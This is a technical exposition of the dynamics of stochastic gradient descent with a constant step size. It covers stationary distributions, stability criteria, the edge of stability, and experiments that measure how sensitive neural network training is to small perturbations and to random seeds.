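On the loss $\frac12h\theta^2$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a constant step with $0<\gamma h<2$ removes the start geometrically, by a factor $1-\gamma h$ per step, but leaves the iterate with a long-run variance of

$$v = \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{h(2-\gamma h)}.$$

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) contains a short proof that, with Gaussian noise, the distribution of the iterate tends to a normal distribution with mean 0 and this variance. This distribution is stationary, meaning that a further step leaves it unchanged, although the iterate itself keeps moving.

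For the data 1, 2 and 6, where $h=1$ and $\sigma^2=14/3$, the formulas give the following values.

| Step size | Steps that shrink a starting gap 100-fold | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 44 | 9.4 |

With step size 1, each iterate is the last number drawn. With step size 1.9, each step overshoots the mean and leaves 90% of the error on the other side, so the effect of the starting point fades as fast as with step size 0.1, but much more noise accumulates.

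Two runs with the same random draws therefore merge, although neither converges. With independent draws and a step size of 0.1, the gap between them keeps a standard deviation of about 0.7, however long they run.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the same for strongly convex losses in general. Let $\mu$ be the convexity constant, and suppose that the gradient estimates at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points, in root mean square. If two runs share the same noise, one step multiplies the mean-square gap between them by at most $1-2\mu\gamma+L^2\gamma^2$. This is the factor found earlier for small perturbations, and it is below 1 if $\gamma<2\mu/L^2$. There is therefore exactly one stationary distribution, and runs from every start approach it. Its mean-square distance from the minimiser is of order $\gamma$. In a simulated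 linear regression with step 0.02, Li and colleagues started runs up to 100,000 away from the origin, and the gap between each of these runs and one started at the minimiser shrank exponentially.

The limit on the step size can be much lower than for gradient descent without noise. In linear regression with one standard normal input $x$ per step, the batch curvature $x^2$ averages 1, so ordinary gradient descent is stable for steps up to 2. With sampled inputs, each step multiplies the mean-square gap by $\mathbb E(1-\gamma x^2)^2 = 1-2\gamma+3\gamma^2$, which is below 1 only for $\gamma<2/3$. Li and colleagues show that the stationary distribution cannot have a finite variance when $\gamma\ge 2/3$. Even at $\gamma=1$, where the mean-square gap doubles at every step, the average of $\ln|1-x^2|$ is $-0.42$, so in a typical run the gap shrinks by about a third per step.

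### The average of the iterates

Li and colleagues prove that the average of the iterates converges almost surely, at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$ when the noise has finite variance. Its limit is the mean of the stationary distribution, which usually differs from the minimiser. In the long run the average step is zero, so the average gradient is zero too. If the loss is steeper on one side of the minimum, the iterates must therefore spend more time on the flatter side. In one dimension, the resulting offset is about $-\gamma\sigma^2f'''/(4h^2)$, where $f'''$ is the third derivative at the minimum.

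The average also depends on the starting point for longer than the last iterate does. On the quadratic, a starting error $\theta_1$ adds about $\theta_1/(\gamma hn)$ to the average. In the three-number example with step 0.1 and a starting error of 100, this contribution is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, which is five times the standard deviation of the average. The contribution to the last iterate is below $10^{-450}$.

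Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, show that in general no step size removes both the offset and the effect of the start. Relative to the noise, the offset is of order $\sqrt n\,\gamma$ and the effect of the start is of order $1/(\sqrt n\,\gamma)$, so changing $\gamma$ to reduce one increases the other. They study two remedies. The first discards the early iterates, which allows smaller steps. The second runs SGD with steps $\gamma$ and $2\gamma$ on the same data and combines the iterates as $2\theta_n(\gamma)-\theta_n(2\gamma)$, which cancels the leading part of the offset.

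### The shape of the stationary distribution

For a small constant step size $\gamma$ on a smooth, strongly convex loss, the stationary distribution of SGD is nearly Gaussian. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, proves that, after division by $\sqrt\gamma$, its distance from a Gaussian is of order $\sqrt\gamma$, where distance means the least average displacement that turns one distribution into the other. The theorem covers bounded noise with memory.

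The scale $\sqrt\gamma$ depends on positive curvature at the minimum. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, study convex losses that grow like the $m$-th power of the distance near the minimiser, with $m\ge2$. For these losses the iterates spread over a distance of order $\gamma^{1/m}$. With $\gamma=0.01$, that is about 0.3 for $m=4$ and 0.1 for $m=2$, up to constants. For $f=\theta^4/4$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the stationary density of the rescaled iterate $y=\theta/\gamma^{1/4}$ is proportional to $e^{-y^4/(2\sigma^2)}$, which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian.

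SGD also forgets its starting point more slowly when the minimum is flat. Zhang and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the distance to the stationary distribution by at most $1-c\gamma^{m-1}$ for some constant $c>0$. For $m=4$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this bound allows forgetting to take on the order of a million steps. A scaling estimate suggests about $\gamma^{-3/2}$, or 1,000 steps, for runs already fluctuating at the typical distance from the minimiser.

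If the loss has several minima, a unique stationary distribution can exist that no real run lasts long enough to reach. For the double well $\frac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the barrier has height $\frac14$ and the temperature is $\gamma/2$, so crossing from one well to the other takes algorithmic time of order $e^{1/(2\gamma)}$. That is about 150 for $\gamma=0.1$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ for $\gamma=0.01$, so at the smaller step a run effectively never leaves the well in which it settles.

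### Models that fit every example

A large network can often fit every training example exactly. At such a minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient on every example is zero, so there is no gradient noise, and a run that reaches $\theta^*$ stays there whatever data it draws next. Nearby, a run multiplies its error by a random factor at each step and adds nothing. In one dimension, with batch curvature $h_k$ at step $k$ and the error measured from $\theta^*$,

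$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\gamma h_n)\theta_n, \qquad \ln|\theta_{n+1}| = \ln|\theta_1| + \sum_{k\le n}\ln|1-\gamma h_k|.$$

If the batches are independent, the strong law of large numbers shows that the sum, divided by $n$, converges almost surely to

$$\lambda = \mathbb E\ln|1-\gamma h_k|,$$

the Lyapunov exponent per step. If $\lambda<0$, the error tends to zero almost surely, although the step size never shrinks.

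The mean-square error gives a different criterion. Each step multiplies it by $\mathbb E(1-\gamma h_k)^2$, so it converges to 0 when this factor is below 1. This implies $\lambda<0$, by Jensen's inequality, but the converse fails. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The batch loss is $\frac12\theta^2$ or $\frac32\theta^2$ with equal probability, and the step is 1, so each step multiplies the error by 0 or by $-2$. After $n$ steps, a run that started at 1 is at 0 with probability $1-2^{-n}$ and at $(-2)^n$ otherwise. Almost every run reaches 0 and stays there, but the mean square is $4^n/2^n = 2^n$, which comes entirely from the rare runs that have not reached 0, as in the double-or-nothing game.

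A minimum is mean-square stable if the mean-square error stays bounded, and Lyapunov stable if typical errors shrink. To see how much these conditions can differ, suppose the batch curvature is 1 or 10 with equal probability. The table shows the factor by which one step multiplies the size of the error. The typical factor is $e^\lambda$.

| Step size | Root mean square | Typical run | Full-batch gradient descent |
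|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.225 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 5.66 | 0.89 | 3.95 |

Typical runs diverge at step size 0.3 but converge again at 0.9, where full-batch gradient descent diverges. At 0.9 the flat batch removes 90% of the error, which more than offsets the steep batch multiplying it by $-8$. The Lyapunov-stable step sizes have a gap from about 0.23 to 0.87.

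Mean-square stability behaves more regularly. If single examples have curvature with mean $h$ and variance $s^2$, and a batch contains $B$ independent examples, the mean-square error shrinks exactly when

$$\gamma < \frac{2h}{h^2+s^2/B}.$$

For large batches the limit is $\gamma<2/h$, as for gradient descent. For small batches the ratio of step size to batch size is limited instead, to roughly $\gamma/B<2h/s^2$. Meterez and colleagues explain that in many dimensions the covariance matrix of the error follows a linear recursion, and that stability depends on the recursion's largest eigenvalue. Lowering $\gamma$ and $\gamma/B$ can destroy Lyapunov stability but never mean-square stability.

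### Which minima a run can settle at

When the minima form a manifold, no single minimum attracts a whole neighbourhood. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore call a minimum $\theta^*$ locally stable if SGD can converge arbitrarily close to it. More precisely, some neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ must contain a set of starting points with positive volume from which a run has a positive probability of staying in the neighbourhood and converging to a minimum as near to $\theta^*$ as desired.

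For full-batch gradient descent with step $\gamma$, a minimum is locally stable if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there, called the sharpness, is below $2/\gamma$, and unstable if it is above. On the loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$, the sharpness at a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so with step $\frac12$ gradient descent generally cannot settle at a minimum where this exceeds 4. A run from $(2.5, 0.41)$ starts within 0.01 of the minimum $(2.5, 0.4)$, but moves away in growing oscillations and ends near $(-1,-1)$ in fewer than 20 steps. Gradient flow from the same point would stop almost at once. Here the step size determines which minima are available, even to a run that starts close to an excluded one.

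For SGD the Lyapunov exponent takes the place of the sharpness. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, consider the matrices $I-\gamma H_\Xi$, with $H_\Xi$ the Hessian of batch $\Xi$ at $\theta^*$, restricted to the directions perpendicular to the manifold. Let $\lambda(\theta^*)$ be the Lyapunov exponent of their random product. If $\theta^*$ is regular, it is locally stable when $\lambda(\theta^*)<0$ and not locally stable when $\lambda(\theta^*)>0$. The theorem leaves the case $\lambda(\theta^*)=0$ open. Regularity requires that

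- for every batch, neither the restricted matrix nor its difference from the identity is singular;
- no finite collection of proper subspaces is carried into itself by all the batch matrices.

A generic minimum meets both requirements. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) had earlier stated a similar criterion, that SGD is stable in probability at a point if and only if the Lyapunov exponent there is negative.

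The proof is harder than for gradient descent because a random product with a negative exponent can grow for a long time before it shrinks, and the run may meanwhile leave the region where the linear approximation holds. For the same reason, the theorem guarantees convergence only with positive probability. The result is local and does not estimate how likely a run from a distant initialisation is to arrive near a given minimum.

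### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually leaves the region where classical theory guarantees descent. The sharpness rises during training until it reaches about $2/\gamma$, then hovers there, often slightly above. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

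Mini-batch SGD behaves differently. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained networks on image data and found that the sharpness of the full loss levels off below $2/\gamma$, and lower for smaller batches. The quantity that reaches $2/\gamma$ is what they call Batch Sharpness,

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,[\,g_B\cdot H_Bg_B\,]}{\mathbb E\,\|g_B\|^2},$$

where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $B$. The threshold comes from the change in the batch loss during its own step. To second order this change is $-\gamma\|g_B\|^2+\frac12\gamma^2\,g_B\cdot H_Bg_B$, which averages to zero when Batch Sharpness equals $2/\gamma$.

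Constant-step SGD always oscillates, so oscillation alone does not show that curvature limits the run. A ratio equal to $2/\gamma$ does not always show this either. In the stationary regime of the three-number example, the mean square of the gradient estimate divided by that of the true gradient is exactly $2/\gamma$, or 20 for step 0.1, although the curvature is 1. Andreyev and Beneventano separate the two kinds of oscillation by raising the step size or shrinking the batch in the middle of a run. Either change only widens an oscillation caused by noise, but makes the loss shoot up if curvature is the cause. In their experiments, the loss shot up in response only after Batch Sharpness had reached $2/\gamma$.

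Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, offer an explanation for why the curvature stops rising. They derive approximate equations for the mean and covariance of many SGD runs. In one direction, with mean curvature $h$, variance $s^2$ of the curvature between batches and gradient noise $\sigma^2$, the leading terms for the variance $C$ are

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -2hC + \gamma(h^2+s^2)\,C + \gamma\sigma^2.$$

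With $s=0$ the stationary value is the $v$ of the quadratic, and the variance grows without limit if $h>2/\gamma$. Differences between batches lower this threshold. The usual approximation of SGD by a diffusion omits the term $\gamma h^2C$, so it has no instability. The mean descends the loss plus $\frac12Ch$. When the curvature passes the threshold, $C$ grows, the extra term pushes the mean towards flatter regions, and the curvature falls again. In tests on small linear and nonlinear networks, the equations predicted the average path better than gradient flow did, but they failed where the distribution of the runs was far from Gaussian.

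### Testing the quadratic model on a language model

These stability results rest on quadratic approximations, and Meterez and colleagues tested how long such approximations hold. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of web text, with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by a running average of its squared gradients. At every tenth of training they replaced the network with its linearisation around the current parameters, trained the linearised model for the next tenth, and evaluated the result on the true network. In a second version they also replaced the loss with a quadratic.

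The linearised network and the quadratic approximation predicted the decrease in loss well late in training and poorly early on. With a decaying step size and a start from the 90% checkpoint, the linearised network's prediction stayed within 10% of the actual decrease for the rest of training at all three batch sizes, and the quadratic's did so for at least 8.4% of the total training budget. From the halfway point, the linearised network stayed within 10% for 1.0–2.3% of the budget and the quadratic for 0–1.9%. From the 10% checkpoint, neither did so for more than 0.3%. The agreement was much worse with a constant step size.

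Meterez and colleagues built the quadratic from the part of the Hessian that is never negative, so it has no negative curvature and therefore no saddles that could magnify a small difference between runs. The true network could still magnify differences this way, even if the quadratic matches its loss well.

They then measured how close training was to instability. Around each of several checkpoints, they froze Adam's rescaling, ran SGD on the quadratic with the step size and batch size multiplied by factors from $\frac14$ to 4, and counted how many of ten runs diverged. They had first removed the most extreme 1% of sequences, because almost every setting diverged when these were included. Half the original step size was always stable, so every run was within about a factor of two of the boundary. For batches of 1 and 64, the boundary followed a fixed ratio of step size to batch size, which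 suggests that noise caused the instability. For batches of 1,024, it depended only on the step size, as at the full-batch edge of stability.

In some cases a setting was stable but became unstable when the step size and batch size were both halved. Mean-square stability rules this out, so Meterez and colleagues infer that some training takes place where typical runs are stable but the mean square is not. They tested one architecture, one size and one optimiser.

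### Bounded runs that may diverge from each other

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, argue that at the edge of stability nearby runs separate exponentially while all of them stay in a bounded region. They describe that region as a random pullback attractor, which is defined for a fixed sequence of batches extending infinitely far into the past. If runs start from all points of a bounded set at ever earlier times, the attractor is the smallest compact set that their present positions approach. On a strongly convex loss with a small constant step, it is a single point, because runs with the same data merge. On the quadratic that point is $-\gamma\sum_{k\ge1}(1-\gamma h)^{k-1}\xi_{-k}$, where $\xi_{-k}$ is the noise $k$ steps ago. At the edge of stability, Tuci and colleagues expect a larger set, typically a fractal.

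They argue for divergence by linearisation. A displacement along an eigenvector with curvature $\alpha$ changes by the factor $|1-\gamma\alpha|$ per step, which exceeds 1 if $\alpha>2/\gamma$. They conclude that the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive if this holds on average along the run.

Small differences in sharpness can determine whether the average is positive. If the sharpness stays 2% above $2/\gamma$ and its direction does not turn, a displacement grows by 4% per step, or $10^{17}$-fold in 1,000 steps. If the sharpness alternates between 5% above and 5% below, the displacement is multiplied by 1.1 and 0.9 in turn, so it shrinks by 1% every two steps.

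Their measure of expansion also differs from the Lyapunov exponent, and it can be positive even when runs merge. It averages the logarithm of each step's largest stretching factor, taken at the point of the attractor where that factor is greatest, but successive steps can stretch different directions. Suppose the step size is 1 and there are two equally likely batches, one with curvatures 3 and 0.9 along two axes and the other with these values swapped. Every step doubles some displacement, so the measure is $\ln 2$. But the factor along each axis is equally likely to be $-2$ or 0.1, so a typical displacement shrinks by more than half per step on average.

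Tuci and colleagues compute a dimension for the attractor from the expansion and contraction rates. They prove that this dimension bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, assuming among other things that the attractor exists. They estimated the dimension from Hessian spectra of small image classifiers, of networks that learn modular addition, and of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The dimension correlated with the measured gap more consistently than the sharpness did. In the smallest classifier, the largest expansion rate on its own had a weak negative correlation with the gap. The dimension's correlation with the gap supports it as a predictor of generalisation but is only indirect evidence of chaos, because the main experiments did not start two runs close together with the same batches and record whether they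 separated.

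## Measurements of sensitivity in neural network training

Researchers can make same-noise comparisons on real neural networks by fixing every random seed and using deterministic arithmetic.

### Changing a single bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a ResNet-14, an image classifier with 14 layers, for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10. They then repeated the run after changing the last binary digit of one weight in the first layer, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks made different mistakes.

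Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only in one such bit. On average, two of them disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Networks with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7%, and so did networks that differed in every source of randomness at once, including data order and random image cropping. Combining the sources of variation did not increase the disagreement. If training magnifies any small difference until it reaches a ceiling, the size and origin of that difference have little effect on the final disagreement.

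Jordan (2024) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* with a 9-layer ResNet, multiplying a single weight by 1.001. The table gives the share of test predictions that differed between two runs. The language model is a small recurrent network that predicts words.

| Network and data | One weight changed slightly | All random seeds changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.6% | 10.7% |
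| ResNet-18, ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank (Summers and Dinneen) | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small network, MNIST digits (Summers and Dinneen) | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| 9-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10, 128 epochs (Jordan) | 5.14% | 5.19% |

The tiny change had a clearly smaller effect than new seeds on the easy MNIST digits. The same was true in Jordan's shortest runs, where the change caused disagreement on 7.0–7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for new seeds.

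Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change barely altered the whole training path of a linear classifier, whose loss is convex, and changed none of its test predictions. When they added one hidden layer, the final accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

### Different mistakes, equal quality

Runs can disagree without some being better than others. Jordan trained the 9-layer network 60,000 times for 64 epochs, varying only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But when he split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

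Most of the variation therefore comes from the choice of test images. To separate it from real differences in quality, let $e_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. If the errors on different images were independent, the error rate on $n$ images would vary between runs with variance

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i(1-e_i).$$

Any excess over this value means that some networks are better overall. Jordan proves that the excess, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance between networks in accuracy over all images of the same kind. The estimated standard deviation is 0.52 points after 4 epochs and 0.033 points after 64, so the runs become more alike in quality as they approach convergence.

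Accuracy varies more between runs on unfamiliar kinds of image. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on new photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a new task, can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger.

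### Perturbing one of two identical runs

Kwok and colleagues test whether two runs end in the same valley of the loss, which disagreement between their predictions does not show. They train a network up to a chosen step, copy it, and add a small random displacement to the copy's weights. They then train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same image augmentation and no other randomness. They take the displacement from the gradient of one extra batch or draw it from a Gaussian distribution, and scale it relative to the typical size of the random initial weights.

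Their main measure is the loss barrier. If the two runs end at $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the barrier is the largest amount by which the training loss on the straight line between them exceeds the value interpolated from the two ends:

$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}\Bigl[f(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha f(\theta) - (1-\alpha)f(\theta')\Bigr].$$

On a convex loss the barrier is zero. In the double well $\frac14(x^2-1)^2$, the barrier between runs that end at $-1$ and $1$ is $\frac14$, the height of the local maximum at $0$.

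A barrier can separate two minimisers that compute the same function. For the loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$, the minimisers $(2,\frac12)$ and $(\frac12,2)$ give the same product, and a curve of minimisers joins them, but the straight line between them has a barrier of about 0.16. Similarly, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss curves can join independently trained neural networks, but the straight line between them often crosses a high barrier. The straight line usually has low loss only if the networks shared the early part of training or the neurons of one are rearranged to match the other's.

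Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with a step size that rose during the first 500 steps and then fell linearly. Displacing the weights at initialisation by 0.01% of their initial scale led to a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. The same displacements led to much smaller barriers when applied after about 125 steps (0.5% of training). Halfway through training, only displacements of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

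The barriers may arise because the two runs learn the same function with their hidden neurons in a different order. Reordering a layer's neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the output. Kwok and colleagues searched for the order that brings the two networks' weights closest together. This did not lower the barriers at all, although the same method partly lowers barriers between networks with different initial weights. They conclude that the runs probably learn different functions, but concede that a better matching method might still find a low barrier. Their networks were convolutional. Transformers have further symmetries, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how aligning these can reduce or remove barriers.

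A longer warm-up (the initial period of rising step sizes), a larger batch, and a shallower and wider network made training less sensitive, while weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) and Adam increased sensitivity. Even the wide network with the longer warm-up had barriers after displacements at initialisation.

Other researchers have branched runs by training copies of a network on different batches from some epoch on, and these copies also separate less when the split occurs later. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the average loss on the line between the copies' final weights fell as the split moved later. It also reports a second kind of barrier, where the curvature rises along the line while the loss stays low. This barrier can confine a run because noise tends to keep SGD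 out of sharper regions, and it became relatively more important late in training.

### Fine-tuned models

A pretrained network starts far from a random initialisation, and Kwok and colleagues found that this usually makes fine-tuning more stable in vision tasks. The effect depends on the tasks. A ResNet-50 trained first on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and then on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) was less sensitive than one trained in the opposite order.

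Results for language models were mixed. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from the MultiBERT collection after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, which test whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the models with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. In the vision experiments, runs that ended further apart in parameter space also had higher barriers, but in the language models distance and barrier height had little or no correlation.

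### Whether the gap grows exponentially

In their ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues did not observe the exponential growth that linearisation predicts under negative curvature. The distance and the barrier rose more gradually, and the curves for displacements of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. This may be because the exponential phase ended very early. Once the two runs are far enough apart for the curvature to differ between them, the growth of the distance no longer depends on its initial size.

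Two other groups did see an exponential phase in small networks. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), the distance between networks with nearly equal initial weights grew exponentially for about 30 epochs. No initialisation gave exponential growth at low step sizes, but nearly every one did at high step sizes. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), describes this change with step size as a transition to chaos.

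Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, computed the full Hessian at every step for small classifiers of digits and clothing images. For most of training, almost none of the eigenvalues exceeded $2/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the step size, so negative curvature was stretching small displacements. The number of negative eigenvalues fell during training.

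They then removed the stretching directions from each update, and the networks stalled at a much lower accuracy. Removing every direction of positive curvature did much less harm. In these networks, most of the learning happens along the directions that magnify small differences, so removing them to make training insensitive to initialisation would also impair learning.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponents were positive early on and then tended towards zero. This would happen if a displacement grew for a while and then stopped growing, because the exponent is the average exponential growth rate over all the steps so far.

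Two runs that started 0.1 apart kept separating even after their training accuracy levelled off. Herrmann and colleagues fitted the distance between them with $\sqrt{\alpha t^2+\beta t}$, which combines a steady drift with a random walk. The distance reached about 1 in a typical run, compared with about 6.4 between two independent random initialisations. Herrmann and colleagues could not run long enough to see whether the distance eventually stops growing.

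### The full sensitivity matrix of a small network

All these experiments follow a few displacements at a time. Belrose and Scherlis instead computed the whole sensitivity matrix for a network with 4,810 parameters and one hidden layer of 64 neurons. They trained it for 25 epochs with momentum on small images of handwritten digits, until the training loss was almost zero.

The singular values fall into three groups without sharp boundaries. About 500 are greater than 1, some by orders of magnitude; about 3,000 are extremely close to 1; and about 750 are below 1. The remaining values lie between these groups. For the 3,000 values near 1, the input and output directions are almost the same, so training leaves a displacement in one of these directions nearly unchanged.

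In the retraining test described earlier, the linear prediction held for shifts up to size 1,000 along a direction with a singular value near 1, and these shifts hardly moved the final weights in any other direction. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the prediction broke down below size 1, and larger shifts moved the final weights more outside the predicted direction than along it. Belrose and Scherlis show no such results for the group of directions that shrinks displacements, so it is unknown how far the linear prediction holds there.

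Moving the final weights along the 3,000 near-1 directions barely changed predictions on ordinary test digits. On images of white noise, it changed them about as much as moving along the other directions, and on digits with inverted colours its effect was no longer dramatically smaller. This can happen when, for example, a corner pixel is blank in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel receive no gradient and keep their initial values. They have no effect on images where the pixel is blank, but they do affect images where it is lit.

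The data determine most of this structure. Networks with different random initial weights had similar near-1 directions, and so did a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. When Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise instead of digits, very few singular values were close to 1. They also trained the network with its weights confined to a fixed set of directions. It trained well with about 300 directions from the shrinking group, but needed around 4,000 from the near-1 group.

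That result does not contradict the finding that removing directions of negative curvature stalls training, because the two experiments remove different directions. Herrmann and colleagues recompute the directions they remove at every step, whereas Belrose and Scherlis choose a fixed set of directions by their effect over the whole run. A direction that shrinks displacements over the whole run can still have negative curvature at some steps.

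### Forgetting the scale of the initial weights

Rescaling all the initial weights changes them much more than any of these displacements. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, multiplied the random initial weights of a ResNet-9 by 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained ten seeds of each on CIFAR-10. With SGD, batches of 128 and an initial step size of 0.001, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed the spread.

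Other settings reduced or removed the spread. Adam reduced it from about 26.5 points to 4.3, and SGD with a step size of 0.01 and a strong penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3. A standard well-tuned recipe (step size 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation) gave no measurable spread and an accuracy of 94.2%.

Das and colleagues explain these differences with clocks that measure how much forgetting a schedule allows. For steps $\gamma_k$, batches of $B$ examples and a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, two of the clocks are

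$$\mathcal T_{\text{noise}} = \frac1B\sum_k\gamma_k^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k\gamma_k.$$

The first quantity measures the effect of taking finite, noisy steps, and it depends much more on the step size than on the length of training. Training 17 times longer at the same step size multiplies it by 17, while a step size 100 times larger multiplies it by 10,000. This agrees with the measurements, where a step size of 0.1 cut the spread from 26.5 points to 8.1 without any weight penalty.

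The second clock, $\mathcal T_{\text{decay}}$, follows from the quadratic case because the penalty acts like a curvature of $\lambda$. If only the penalty acted on the weights, a fraction of about $e^{-\mathcal T_{\text{decay}}}$ of their initial values would remain. In the run with step size 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.01$, this fraction is under 1%.

Under the Robbins-Monro conditions, the sum of squared step sizes, which tracks forgetting through noise, is finite, while the sum of step sizes, which tracks forgetting through weight decay, diverges. If forgetting does depend on these sums in this way, noise alone may never erase the initial scale, but a weight penalty eventually does. The evidence comes from one family of networks on one data set, and the measured sensitivities follow the sums only approximately.

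Adam and weight decay made the runs of Kwok and colleagues more sensitive to small displacements, but they made the accuracy in this experiment less dependent on the initial scale. These findings are compatible because runs started at different scales can reach the same accuracy and still end in different valleys of the loss.

### Language models across seeds

Experiments on larger language models have mostly compared different random seeds, without a control that applies only a single small displacement. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs with different initial weights and data order. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. As in the image classifiers, either source of randomness alone produced nearly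 as much variation as both together.

The variation in loss is small, but performance on particular tasks can vary more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), several benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Scores on the HellaSwag benchmark and the loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable. With three seeds, a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across several tasks, but its scores on a grammar test spread over 1.6 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that rerunning a fine-tuning with a new seed changed results by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

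Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the difference between seeds through training. They compared the next-word predictions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds of each size, and measured the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities. They found four phases:

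1. Up to about step 16, all models predict nearly uniform probabilities, so they resemble each other for a trivial reason.
2. Until about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each word is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they separate sharply as they begin to use the context.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest end about as far apart as they began.

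The loss fell throughout, so the models diverged while each was improving. For rare words, the final predictions were less alike than at initialisation. The analysis used 4,662 words or word pieces of English text. The step size was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected their timing.

### Why early shoves matter most

Near a minimum, late perturbations leave the largest displacement, but in the ResNet experiments early perturbations matter most. Both are true because early training differs from the approach to a minimum and the experiments measure something other than displacement.

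Early in training, the network moves through regions with many directions of negative curvature, where displacements grow. It has also not yet entered a valley, so a small displacement can change which one it enters. In the double well, a run that follows the gradient flow from 0.01 ends at 1, but a shove of $-0.02$ at the start sends it to $-1$. By the time the run reaches 0.577, only a leftward shove of more than 0.577 can do so. Near the end, a shove of 0.01 leaves the two runs some distance apart, but the barrier is zero because they are in the same well, so the barrier does not measure distance within a valley.

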